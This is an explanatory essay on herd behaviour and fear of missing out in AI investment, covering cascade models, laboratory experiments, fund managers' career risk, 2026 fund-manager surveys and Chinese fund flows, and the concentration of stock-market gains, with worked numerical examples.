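The insurers all pay the same price, but each purchase of a share can raise the price for the next buyer. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that this price adjustment prevents herding altogether when traders are unsure only about how some event affects a share's value.

Bikhchandani and Sharma give an example, restated here in dollars. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if a company succeeds and nothing if it fails, with even odds, so the price starts at $50. Private signals are again right two times in three. The first investor has a good signal and buys. Dealers infer her signal and raise the price to $67. If the next investor has a bad signal, he values the share at $50 and doesn't buy. If he has a good signal, he values it at $80 and buys. Either way he acts on his own signal,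 and dealers can learn from what he does. He gains nothing by copying earlier buyers because the price already reflects what they knew.

The simple cascade is therefore a poor explanation of why investors buy Alphabet shares. It works better for decisions in which early movers don't raise the price for those who follow. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, suggest several such decisions, including companies' choices of research areas, mergers, and investors' requests for shares in a public offering at a fixed price. Such decisions also include a company's decision to adopt an AI system and, usually, a venture fund's decision to join a funding round on terms that another investor has already negotiated.

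Herding can still occur in markets where prices move, if there is more than one kind of uncertainty. For example, dealers who don't know whether anything has happened to a company may take a run of purchases for ordinary trading and raise the price only a little. Traders who know that something has happened will read more into the same purchases, so they may think the share is cheap and buy it even if their own information is mildly unfavourable. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made during it.

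Prices can be badly wrong when traders don't know how good each other's information is. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a market in which some traders have very accurate information, others are close to guessing, and nobody knows how many there are of each. If everyone is buying, it may be because well-informed traders agree or because poorly informed traders have mistaken one another for experts, and an outsider can't tell which. Investors in private AI developers face a similar problem, since they can't easily tell whether a developer's other backers have studied its accounts or are relying on each other.

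Booms and busts may be rare, at least in Avery and Zemsky's model. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) cites an estimate by the economist Christophe Chamley that the probability of one occurring in the model is about one in a million.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, recreated the insurers' problem with coloured balls. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six participants then took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they thought it was. Correct answers earned cash. Each ball had a two in three chance of indicating the right urn. Cascades formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds in which early announcements made it rational to ignore one's own ball,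 and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

People who all make the same choice are not necessarily in a cascade, because some might have chosen differently if their own private information had been stronger. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) tested for this difference by measuring participants' beliefs as well as their choices, and by giving them private information that could vary in strength. The analysis also allowed for possible errors by earlier participants, which a sensible observer should consider before copying them.

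Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino (2009) tested whether price adjustments prevent herding among finance professionals. Participants took turns trading an asset and stated what they would do after either possible signal about its value, so the experimenters could see when someone would have bought regardless of the signal. When the price adjusted to each trade as theory says it must to rule out herding, the professionals seldom herded. Some instead traded against the trend, which the theory doesn't predict. When participants were unsure whether there had been any news about the asset, they herded more often, but less than theory predicts.

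These results support both the cascade theory and the objection to it. But unlike the participants with the urns, a company watching its rivals doesn't know exactly how reliable everyone's information is.

### A boom built on a shared error

The insurers' trials are independent, so their errors tend to cancel out when pooled. But companies judging a new technology often read the same news, see the same demonstrations and rely on the same test results. If these make the technology look better than it is, many companies will be too optimistic at once. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel based a model of booms on this possibility.

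In the model, firms choose between an old technology and a new one that may turn out better or worse. They won't find out which until the new technology matures, at a date nobody can predict. Each firm starts with a private impression of the new technology, which contains both its own error and an error common to all firms. In every period, each firm also sees roughly how many others have adopted the technology, but not exactly, because a few firms adopt or refuse at random.

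In the simplest version of the model, the technology is good, bad, or bad but made to look good by an error that firms share. The paper calls this third case a false positive, and it can produce a boom and bust. Firms see more adoption than they would expect if the technology were simply bad, so they all but rule that case out. The other two cases both become more likely, but firms thought false positives were rare to begin with, so they conclude that the technology is probably good. More of them adopt it, and the rest take this as further evidence that it is good.

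But adoption never quite reaches the level that a good technology would produce. Firms notice the shortfall and increasingly suspect a false positive, until the least optimistic firms drop out. Their exit reveals that many private impressions were never strong enough to support the boom, and adoption collapses even without bad news from outside.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same kind of evidence can first raise confidence and then destroy it. Suppose firms initially see a 30% chance that the technology is good, a 5% chance that it is a false positive and a 65% chance that it is plainly bad. In every period, they see a level of adoption that, compared with a plainly bad technology, is nine times as likely if the technology is good and ten times as likely if it is a false positive.

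| Periods of evidence | Good | False positive | Plainly bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| 1 | 70% | 13% | 17% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | under 1% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | under 1% |
| 20 | 42% | 58% | under 1% |

In the full model, how much firms can learn from the number of adopters depends on how many have adopted. When almost every firm has adopted, the count is weak evidence of private impressions, because firms with mild doubts have adopted too. A large shared error can therefore sustain a long boom during which hardly any firm learns anything. Once some firms drop out, the count becomes informative again, and the others learn the truth quickly. This is why the model's booms can build slowly and end suddenly. In the paper's simulation, no boom occurs when firms cannot learn from one another.

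Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel then put the mechanism into a model of the whole American economy and fitted it to the dot-com period, from late 1995 to early 2001. They used a survey of professional forecasters to set how good or bad the technology could be. The highest growth forecast was 4.19%, in the second quarter of 2000, and the lowest was 0.80%, in the first quarter of 2001. They used the forecasters' disagreement to set how widely private impressions varied in the model.

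In the simulated false-positive case, consumption, employment and output rise together and then fall. Output drops by about 2% from peak to trough, compared with about 3% in the data. Adoption collapses after around five quarters, although the period used to fit the model lasted 22 quarters. The model leaves out debt, and its creators expect adding debt and bankruptcy would deepen the recession.

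The calibration shows that shared error and imitation could produce a boom and bust of roughly the right size, but it is much weaker evidence that they did. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel had little data for several important settings, including the size of the common error, which they deliberately made large. They find it encouraging that booms and busts would follow 15% of new technologies, but that figure is the probability of a false positive that they assumed. They do report that their results hold under some variation in it. The model also can't explain frequent booms, because rational firms that had often seen false positives would stop trusting high adoption.

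A "bad" technology can still be useful. The paper interprets its dot-com result to mean that the economy was not yet ready to use the internet everywhere in 2000, partly because companies lacked the necessary infrastructure and skills.

### What a rival's AI spending reveals

A rival's spending is evidence about AI's prospects only to the extent that the rival would have spent less if its private information had been worse. Suppose an outsider thinks future demand for AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a rival would build a data centre 90% of the time when demand will be strong and 30% of the time when it will be weak, seeing the rival build should raise the outsider's estimated probability of strong demand from 50% to 75%. If the rival is so afraid of being left behind that it would build 80% of the time when demand will be weak, that probability should rise only to 53%, even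 if the data centre costs $50 billion.

Hyperscalers have useful private information about how much computing their customers use, what those customers have ordered and how well unreleased models perform. They also publish how much they spend, which reveals more than a yes-or-no decision would. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by In Ho Lee that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range. The simple cascade model therefore applies less well to hyperscalers' budgets than to an insurer's announcement that it is adopting AI.

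Detailed figures don't prevent shared errors, though. If several cloud companies raise their budgets because the same few AI developers have placed orders with all of them, the increases are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. The developers may be paying with money from investors who were impressed by the cloud companies' spending. An outsider who treats each of these decisions as independent evidence will count the same opinion many times.

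Even a well-founded decision may not be worth copying, because the copier may not benefit in the same way. The insurers in the example would all get the same benefit from the system. But Meta can use its computing power to improve its own advertising, so a smaller company without such a business can't infer that the same investment would pay for itself.

Late in a boom, investors learn very little from one more company joining in, because by then companies with doubts are joining too. They would learn more from a cut by a company that can see demand directly, if demand was the reason for the cut. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion in October, but it did so because of suppliers' delays, not demand.

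## Fund managers who are judged against their peers

A fund manager may buy AI shares even if she thinks the other buyers are wrong. Her clients can't see her skill directly, so they compare her results with an index and other managers' results. She looks worse than everyone who bought if she stays out and the shares rise, but no worse than most of her rivals if she buys and the shares fall. Economists call copying others to protect one's reputation "reputational herding". Unlike the insurers in a cascade, who copy because they think earlier buyers know something, she may copy while expecting to lose her clients' money.

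Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Bank of France, described this attitude in a 2001 speech. He said some investors had concluded that "it is better to be wrong along with everybody else" than to risk being right or wrong alone. *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2010) quotes the speech as an example of a common view among market observers.

### How copying protects a reputation

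Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built the best-known model of the problem. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment, and the second sees what the first did. The model rests on four premises:

- Skilled managers get useful private information, and unskilled managers get information that is worth no more than a coin toss. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the managers themselves.
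- Clients and employers see what each manager did and how the investment turned out, and they revise their opinion of each manager's skill.
- Managers care only about that opinion. The profit itself doesn't matter to them.
- Skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they look at the same facts, while unskilled managers' mistakes are unrelated.

Because of the last premise, a disagreement makes both managers look worse, since two skilled managers would probably have agreed.

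Suppose half of all managers are skilled, and an investment in an AI company is equally likely to succeed or fail. A skilled manager's information is right 80% of the time, and two skilled managers always get the same information. The first manager has invested, but the second has bad information about the company. If clients assume that both managers act on their own information, they will put the chance that the second manager is skilled at:

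| Second manager's choice | If the investment succeeds | If it fails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invests too | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Stays out | 13% | 53% | 33% |

Clients initially see a 50% chance that the second manager is skilled. That estimate falls by only 4 points if both managers are wrong, but by 37 if he alone is wrong. It rises by just 3 points if he alone is right, because clients infer from the disagreement that at least one of the two is unskilled. He invests because he has much more to lose than to gain by disagreeing.

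One good and one bad piece of information leave the odds even, so if success earns his clients $10 and failure costs them $16, investing loses them $3 on average. Clients who understand his motives will learn nothing from his decision to invest, so their opinion of him will stay at 50%. That is still better for him than the 33% he can expect if he stays out and they take it as a sign of bad information.

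In a 2000 comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding usually doesn't require skilled managers to share mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein's conclusion that it does depended on a special assumption, which in this example means exactly even odds at the start. If the odds are even and skilled managers' mistakes are unrelated, the second manager is indifferent between investing and staying out, so only shared mistakes can give him a reason to copy the first.

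Now suppose everyone initially gives the investment a 60% chance of success, and the managers' mistakes are unrelated. Clients judge the second manager only by whether he turns out to be right, and rate his chance of being skilled at 62% if he is and 29% if he isn't. The two managers' information cancels out, so the chance of success is still 60%. The second manager can expect a rating of 48% if he invests and 42% if he stays out, so he invests. With the same payoffs as before, his clients lose 40 cents on average.

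This correction makes the theory more relevant to AI. Managers can herd without sharing mistakes, as long as most people already think that AI will probably succeed. In the simple model, herding is certain to begin eventually if enough managers decide one after another.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also found an exception for managers who know a good deal about their own ability. These managers want to stand out, and for them herding does require shared mistakes. Some of the less able may even contradict earlier managers without good reason, to look confident.

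### What it costs to hold less than the index

The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model worry about one another, but most real managers also worry about a benchmark. Suppose AI shares make up 35% of an index, a manager who finds them expensive keeps only 15% of the fund in them, and all other shares stay flat.

| | AI shares rise 40% | AI shares fall 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index (35% in AI) | +14% | −14% |
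| Manager (15% in AI) | +6% | −6% |
| Manager compared with index | 8 points behind | 8 points ahead |

The gap is the 20-percentage-point difference in AI holdings multiplied by the 40% price change. It is the same size whether prices rise or fall, but the manager may no longer be in the job to benefit from a fall.

If a rise and a fall are equally likely each year, AI shares return nothing on average, and holding fewer of them cuts the clients' risk by more than half without lowering their average return. If trustees dismiss any manager who trails the index by more than 5 points in a year, this manager has a 50% chance of losing the account after the first year and a 75% chance of losing it within two. If the trustees looked only at two-year results, her chance of dismissal would drop to 25%, because she would be ahead of the index after one rise and one fall.

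Dismissing the manager can also hurt the client. Suppose AI shares rise 40% one year and fall 40% the next, and the manager doesn't trade in between. A client who starts with $100 ends up with $97.60 by staying with the cautious manager, or $94.40 by holding the index throughout. A client who moves from the manager to an index fund after the first year ends up with about $87.80, because they missed most of the rise but were fully exposed to the index's fall.

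An AI weight of 35% is plausible. The seven largest technology companies made up about 22% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in November 2022 and about 32% in early 2026, according to Allspring's *AI at a crossroads* (2026). AllianceBernstein's *So, Why Don't You Own It?* puts semiconductor companies alone at 20% of the index at the end of June 2026, four times their share in 2020. If a manager sells AI shares as they rise to keep them at a fixed percentage of her fund, her AI weight is therefore further below the index's each year.

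*Brutal year for stock picking spurs fund exodus* (The Star, 2025) cites a Bloomberg analyst's count that 73% of American equity mutual funds trailed their benchmarks in 2025, the fourth-highest share since 2007. Clients withdrew money even though most managers had done badly together. Reputational herding should have protected these managers if clients had compared them only with one another, but clients could also compare them with a cheap index fund. A manager who copies the index closely avoids falling behind, but struggles to justify charging more than an index fund.

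Ross Mayfield, an investment strategist at the American financial firm Baird, told Gulf Times that being wrong about AI was the more existential risk. But he said the short-term risk for most active managers, "and the career risk", was holding too little of it.

### Young managers and later returns

If managers herd to protect their careers, those with the most to lose should herd most. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison tested this in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), using data on American mutual funds from 1992 to 1994. They found that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less of the risk that would make their results differ from the market's. This fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's exception, since an older manager has had more time to learn how good she is.

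Greenwood and Nagel, however, found in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* that around the peak of the dot-com bubble, younger mutual fund managers held more technology shares than older ones, relative to the benchmarks for their investment styles. The younger managers bought technology shares as prices rose and sold as prices fell, while older managers didn't chase the trend.

These young managers went beyond the benchmark, whereas managers who only wanted to avoid dismissal would have stayed close to it. Greenwood and Nagel suggest that inexperience explains this, because inexperienced participants in laboratory markets also chase trends. Clients made the effect larger by putting a lot of money into the young managers' funds shortly before the peak. These inflows would have rewarded the managers for chasing the trend whatever their reasons, so their age alone doesn't show whether they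 acted out of inexperience or ambition.

Herding should also affect prices. In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, some traders are fund managers who care about their reputations and others trade only for profit. After several managers have bought a share, a manager with bad news about it won't sell, because disagreeing with them would make her look unskilled. A manager with good news will pay more than the share is worth, because buying it also improves her reputation. Dealers notice this and charge her more.

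The price therefore tends to keep rising for a while, since the next trader is probably another manager who will buy or do nothing. Eventually the share's true value becomes known, and on average it is below what the last managers paid. Longer runs of buying lead to larger losses. Traders who care only about profit won't buy at these prices, and those with unfavorable information about the share sell to the dealers.

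Dasgupta and colleagues built the model to explain a puzzle in earlier research. Several studies had found that shares bought by many institutions at once do well in the following months, while studies over longer periods, including one of their own, often found that the gains reverse. The model accounts for both, but only if a manager's own buying can push up the price she pays, either because dealers face little competition or because they want compensation for holding the shares. This price effect should matter less for Alphabet or Nvidia, which have huge numbers of buyers and sellers, than for a small chipmaker.

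### The November 2026 survey

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers for November seems to show them holding shares that they fear. An AI bubble was the top "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage, for 34% of managers, up from 23% in October (Kommersant, *Bank of America*, 2026). A record 38% thought companies were investing too much (John, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, 2026). Yet a net 12% of managers were still overweight technology, meaning they held more of it than their benchmarks did.

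The results don't show that the managers who feared a bubble were also overweight. The net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. It would be 12% if, for example, 40% were overweight, 28% were underweight and the rest were in line with their benchmarks. The 34% who feared a bubble could then all have been among the 60% who weren't overweight. A manager can also call a bubble the largest danger to markets without thinking that one exists.

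Benchmark pressure also doesn't explain well why a manager would be overweight. In the example above, a manager with doubts is safe from criticism if she holds 35% in AI, and holding 40% would expose her to a new risk. Managers who were still overweight in November probably either liked the shares or were competing with rivals who held even more.

Career risk could better explain the 25-point drop since October, when the net figure was 37%, because the drop brought managers as a group closer to their benchmarks. But they also had a shared reason to sell. According to Kommersant, 52% expected in November that at least one hyperscaler would announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October.

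The managers remained in the market. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that their cash fell from 3.9% to 3.6% of assets and that they named betting on semiconductor shares as the most crowded trade. John puts the sample at 169 investors with $461 billion, a small sum compared with the world's stock markets.

### Managers replaced for caution

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that trustees had dismissed managers for holding too few technology shares. According to Hedgeweek's *FCA warns pension trustees against judging fund managers solely on returns*, some of these managers complained to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates fund managers in Britain. They said they had diversified to reduce their clients' dependence on a few American companies, had fallen behind rivals who hadn't diversified, and had then lost their contracts.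 Some managers similarly lost their jobs for avoiding technology shares in the years before 2000.

The Chinese financial news service 中新经纬 summarized a November 26 Financial Times commentary on the same dilemma in *全球基金经理遭遇AI投资难题* (2026). The summary reports that clients may punish managers for tracking error, a measure of how much a fund's returns differ from its benchmark's. When a few companies dominate an index, the easiest way to reduce tracking error is to buy their shares. The commentary mentions some well-known British funds that trailed their benchmarks for three years but beat them over the latest three months, as AI shares fell. Their managers prefer a few companies they consider resilient, so the funds' low technology holdings may reflect that style more than a view on AI.

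These reports support the idea of career risk, but the managers who complained have an interest in blaming the benchmark. Nobody has published a count of how many were dismissed, or shown how they would have fared with the same results in a different sector. Some large clients themselves wanted less exposure to American shares. Cumbo and McDougall reported in *UK. Pensions dump US equities over AI fears* that British pension schemes with more than £200 billion had told the Financial Times they were moving money to other regions or buying protection against a fall.

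### Value managers in China

Several of China's best-known value managers, who look for shares that are cheap relative to a company's profits or assets, moved into AI shares in the second quarter of 2026, just before a sharp fall. Chinese electronics shares rose 90% that quarter, while food and drink shares, which these managers have long favoured, fell 17%, according to 金融界's *失之东隅，收之桑榆* (2026).

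Zhang Kun of E Fund once ran the largest equity mutual fund in mainland China. In the second quarter, his flagship fund sold 71% of its shares in the liquor maker Wuliangye and 75% of its shares in the internet company Alibaba. Two technology companies, the chipmaker SMIC and Dongshan Precision, entered its ten largest holdings in a quarter when their shares rose 76% and 154%, according to 金融界's *公募顶流最新调仓* (2026).

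In July, technology shares in mainland China had their largest monthly fall on record, and prices recovered for the consumer shares that the managers had sold. Liu Yanchun's Invesco Great Wall fund, which had made a similar switch, lost 28% in the month, but Zhang Kun's lost only 1.2%. *Chinese fund managers’ pursuit of AI plays backfires* (2026) attributes the purchases to fear of missing out.

Zhang Kun gave a different reason for selling consumer shares. *China's star fund manager dumps consumer bets in pivot to AI* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that "downside pressure on the economy has exceeded expectations". His flagship fund had gained a second manager in May, so he may not have made the decisions alone. According to 华尔街见闻's *张坤颠覆“张坤”*, in the one fund he still ran by himself, he sold 39% of his Samsung shares and 56% of his shares in the memory-chip maker SK Hynix after large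 gains. Limits on the size of a single holding may have forced some of those sales.

He also set out doubts about AI hardware in his quarterly report. If companies kept spending about $750 billion a year on equipment that lasts six years, the equipment in use would grow from just over $1 trillion to about $4.5 trillion. A shortage of computing today therefore needn't last, and hardware makers' profits could fall even while customers kept buying. He seems more likely to have had mixed views than to have abandoned his judgment to copy others.

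Clients' money flows are better evidence of the pressure. A chip-heavy fund run by Founder Fubon returned 184% in the first half of 2026, more than any other Chinese mutual fund. Clients held 474 million units at the end of March and 3.9 billion at the end of June, so at least 88% of the June units had been bought since March. The fund's assets grew from 588 million yuan to 12.5 billion. The fund then lost 37% from July 1 to July 24, according to 中新经纬's *还能追光吗？* (2026). Fund companies normally charge a percentage of assets, so Founder Fubon had a strong reason to own the shares that were rising, even if the rise might not last.

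Chen Jialin, a Chinese investor, estimated that AI's share of mutual fund portfolios rose from about 40% to over 50% in the second quarter. Rising prices alone could have produced that increase, so it isn't proof that funds rushed to buy. If AI stocks make up 40% of a portfolio and gain 60% while the rest stays flat, their share rises to about 52% without any purchases.

Fund managers who stayed out of AI didn't always fall behind. Zhu Yi's value fund at China Asset Management gained 36% over the year to the middle of 2026, almost 22 percentage points more than its benchmark, without chasing AI in the second quarter. This example comes from an article whose cases were picked because they had done well, so it shows that a cautious manager could succeed, but not how many did.

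### What benchmarks prevent

Benchmarks also protect clients from reckless managers. If a manager puts 70% of a fund into AI shares and they rise 40%, the fund gains 28%, and a client who looks only at that figure might think the manager is brilliant. But an index with 35% in the same shares gains 14% from them, so half of the fund's return came from the market and half from an extra bet on AI that could have lost as much. A limit on tracking error would have prevented that bet. Such limits are especially useful where fees reward gains more than they punish losses.

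A manager's concern for reputation can improve the information available to others. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a case in which someone investing her own money would copy the first investor, but a manager who cared about her reputation would act on her own information, and later investors could learn from it.

A limit on tracking error restricts how far a fund can move from its index, but the index itself may become riskier. If an index has 35% in AI and the manager must keep her AI weight within 5 percentage points of that, she has to hold at least 30%, even if she thinks the shares are worth half their price. When AI's weight in the index rises, so does her minimum holding, although neither she nor her clients have decided to take more risk.

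The Financial Conduct Authority is expected to remind trustees to judge managers by their stated objectives and strategy, and to consider risk and cost as well as returns. Trustees who hired a manager to spread risk should expect her to trail in a technology boom. But a manager who trails because she picked bad shares can also say she was spreading risk. If a skilled manager beats the index by an average of 2 points a year, with a standard deviation of 6 points, trustees would need about 36 years of results to be reasonably sure she wasn't just lucky.

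## Fear of missing out, and when it is reasonable

A fund manager who buys AI shares against her own judgment may be protecting her job. People who invest their own savings don't have that reason, but they may also buy shares they consider poor value because they don't want to be left behind while others get rich. This section uses "fear of missing out" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean accepting worse terms, usually a lower expected return, to avoid falling behind if others gain.

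Suppose Ana expects a broad share fund to earn 7% a year and an equally risky AI fund to earn 5%. If her friends owned no AI shares, she would choose the broad fund. They all do, so she chooses the AI fund. Her fear of missing out costs her 2 percentage points a year. Other motives could lead to the same purchase:

- If she were herding on information, her friends' purchases would persuade her that the AI fund will earn more than 5%. They wouldn't affect her if she already knew everything her friends know.
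- If she were simply optimistic, she would expect the AI fund to earn, say, 9%, and would buy it even if nobody else did.
- If she wanted to avoid regret, she would dread looking back on a gain she had turned down, whether or not anyone else had made it.

As with herding, trading records rarely show which of these motives was behind a trade, so it is hard to say whether fear of missing out led the Chinese value managers to buy AI shares.

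### Why a cautious person may join a losing gamble

People can care about others' wealth without envying them. *Understanding mechanisms underlying peer effects* distinguishes people who care directly about what others consume from people who want scarce goods whose prices depend on what others earn. Someone saving for a home competes with other buyers, so if they get richer, her savings buy less.

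Suppose Ana and Ben have each saved $100,000 for a home. Next year they will spend all of it on the same building and divide the space in proportion to what each pays. Ana needs at least 40% of the building for her family. Before they buy, each can keep the money in cash or invest it in a new technology that is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 70%. An investment of $100,000 would become either $160,000 or $30,000, an average of $95,000, so the expected return is −5%.

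| Ana's share of the building | Technology succeeds | Technology fails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep cash | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both invest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only Ben invests | 38% | 77% | 58% |
| Only Ana invests | 62% | 23% | 42% |

If Ben invests and Ana keeps her cash, she has a 50% chance of ending up with too little space. If she invests too, she is certain to get half the space, because she and Ben will be rich or poor together. So her caution leads her to join a gamble that she knows loses money on average. She would keep her cash if she cared only about her average share of the space, or if she expected Ben to keep his.

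She wouldn't want to invest in a less risky technology with the same expected return. If it were equally likely to gain 20% or lose 30%, she would get at least 45% of the building by staying out.

*Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) reaches similar conclusions in a model of a whole economy. In the model, rational, cautious people overinvest in a risky technology, possibly until its expected return is negative, and they overinvest more when the technology is riskier. They care only about their own consumption, but other people's wealth matters to them because they can't freely trade today what they will own in the future. Similarly, Ana could ignore Ben's investments if she could agree now on a price for half the building.

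The same three economists apply the idea to share prices in *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (2008). In their model, people of the same generation compete for future investment opportunities. If everyone Ana's age gets rich on AI shares, they will bid up the price of whatever she wants to invest in next, and her savings will buy less retirement income. Investors therefore crowd into risky shares and drive down the expected return. They are afraid to trade against the crowd even though the bubble will probably burst and cause large losses. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, by contrast, investors ride a bubble because they expect to profit from it on average.

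An earlier model by DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, in *Diversification as a public good*, shows that this kind of herding can leave people worse off than necessary. Each person's risky portfolio is a sensible choice given what the others have chosen, but a different set of choices would have made some people better off and no one worse off.

The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) summarized these studies as showing that investors fear doing worse than their peers more than they fear losing money. That goes too far, because the studies are theoretical and show how people would invest if they competed for scarce things, but not how many investors do. The argument applies much better to a nurse saving for a flat in San Francisco, who may have to bid against employees of AI companies, than to a retired couple who own their house and plan to stay in it.

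### What people do when they see others' results

Laboratory experiments can show whether people mind being behind others even when it has no other consequences. *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, by Schoenberg and Haruvy, reports on 14 experimental markets with 131 participants recruited at a university. Eight to ten people in each market traded a share over 15 rounds. The share paid a random dividend averaging 24 cents after every round and was worthless after the last one. It was therefore worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents in the final round, and every trader had a sheet listing these values.

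After each round, traders in seven of the markets saw how much the richest trader had, while those in the other seven saw how much the poorest had. Each trader's pay depended only on their own earnings.

| | Traders saw the richest | Traders saw the poorest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price | $3.04 | $1.94 |
| Largest excess of price over value | $2.99 | $1.29 |
| Longest run of rounds with price above value | 11.4 rounds | 7.6 rounds |

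The share's true value averaged $1.92 over the 15 rounds. The average price was almost 60% above that in the markets where traders saw the richest trader, and about equal to it in the others, where underpricing in some rounds offset overpricing in the rest. Traders also rated how they felt about their results. Knowing they had come first raised winners' final ratings as much as an extra $47 would have, although the average payment was under $19. That estimate is based on only seven winners.

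The experiment doesn't show that seeing the richest trader's results causes bubbles. In two earlier markets where traders saw nobody else's results, the average price was $2.35, between the other two figures and not significantly different from either. The price difference may have arisen because seeing the poorest trader's results made people more careful, rather than because seeing the richest trader's results made them bolder. Schoenberg and Haruvy also found no significant evidence that traders who were behind bought more shares. And a trader who saw a large total might have concluded that buying shares was profitable, which would be learning rather than fear of missing out.

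Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the investment game described in their 2016 draft, participants played in groups of six for eight rounds. Each round, they divided their money between a safe asset that paid 1.5% and a risky one that paid 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset. Some groups saw an anonymous league table after every round, but the rankings did not affect their pay.

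Professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see how they ranked, but students took more risk only when their pay depended on their rank. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) later noted that the effect on professionals also appeared when the game made no mention of investing.

Because the table was anonymous, these professionals weren't protecting their careers. But the risky asset had the higher expected return. A participant who borrowed as much as possible had an expected return of 5.7% a round, with twice the standard deviation. The experiment therefore shows that professionals who are behind will accept more risk, but not that they will accept a lower expected return.

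The two experiments also produced different results for students, possibly because a full league table shows people who are doing badly as well as those doing well. Neither experiment tests DeMarzo and colleagues' explanation, since the participants weren't competing to buy anything with their winnings.

### The few shares that produce most of the gains

Fear of missing out is more reasonable when missing out is very costly. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) studied about 25,300 companies listed on the main American exchanges between 1926 and 2016. He calculated how much more each company's shareholders gained than they would have earned on Treasury bills (short-term loans to the American government). The total was nearly $35 trillion. The best 1,092 companies, about 4%, accounted for all of it, and the rest together did no better than Treasury bills. The most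 common lifetime return on a single stock was a loss of about 100%.

Gains have become even more concentrated since then. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) finds that 46 of 29,081 companies account for half of a $91 trillion gain over the century to 2025. From 2017 to 2025, 13 companies produced half the gain, and Nvidia alone produced 9.3%. Bessembinder is most struck that this concentration is accelerating, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Best investments over the last 100 years?* (2026).

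Most shares can lose money even when the average return is zero, partly because a share can lose no more than 100% but can gain far more. Compounding adds to the effect. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 20% each year. After two years, it has a 25% chance of being up 44%, a 50% chance of being down 4% and a 25% chance of being down 36%. Its average return is zero, but it has a 75% chance of losing money.

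These findings mean that most individual shares, including most AI shares, may turn out badly, even though they may seem to favour buying AI shares in case one is the next Nvidia. Bessembinder simulated an investor who held one randomly chosen share each month for 90 years. The investor ended up behind the market in 96% of the simulations and behind Treasury bills in 73%.

Buying shares in a moderate number of companies doesn't solve the problem. An investor who picked 100 companies at random from the 7,820 in the 2017–2025 data would have had about an 85% chance of holding none of the top 13. A fund that tracks the whole American market would have held them all. Bessembinder accepts that a skilled stock-picker could do better, and that some investors may knowingly give up diversification for a small chance of a huge gain. He suggests that everyone else ask, "Do I think I have the skill?"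 (quoted in Morrow, 2026, *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*).

The fear is much more reasonable for someone who owns no shares. American shares returned an average of 10.1% a year from 1926 to 2025, compared with 3.3% for Treasury bills (Morrow, 2026, *The last century was great for US stocks*). At those rates, $1,000 grows to about $17,900 in 30 years in shares and $2,650 in Treasury bills. Future returns may be lower, and an index fund bought near the top of a boom can take years to recover.

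An index fund misses any rise in a company's value before it goes public. A venture fund can try to capture those gains, but its partners can't buy a little of every private company, so one missed deal may cost them most of a fund's profit. This makes their fear of missing a winner easier to justify than that of an ordinary investor who could buy an index fund. They can still misjudge a company or pay too much for it.

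### AI shares as insurance

A translator who may lose her work to AI has another reason to own AI shares. If AI replaces her, the companies that supply it may be very profitable, and gains on their shares could make up for some of her lost income. She might reasonably accept a lower expected return on them, just as she pays more for home insurance than she expects to get back.

*Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) models this motive for new technology in general. Inventors keep part of the gains from their ideas, and nobody can buy a stake in ideas that don't exist yet, so even people who own shares in innovative companies can lose out. To offset some of that risk, investors accept lower expected returns on shares in companies with strong growth prospects. The paper also estimates the value of new inventions from share price reactions to patents. When that value rose, growth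 companies' shares tended to beat other shares, and inequality tended to increase.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from it. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "negative AI singularity", a sudden advance in AI that makes the economy richer but the typical household poorer. If this happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI stocks rise to 3.2 times their previous level, and those on other stocks to 1.2 times.

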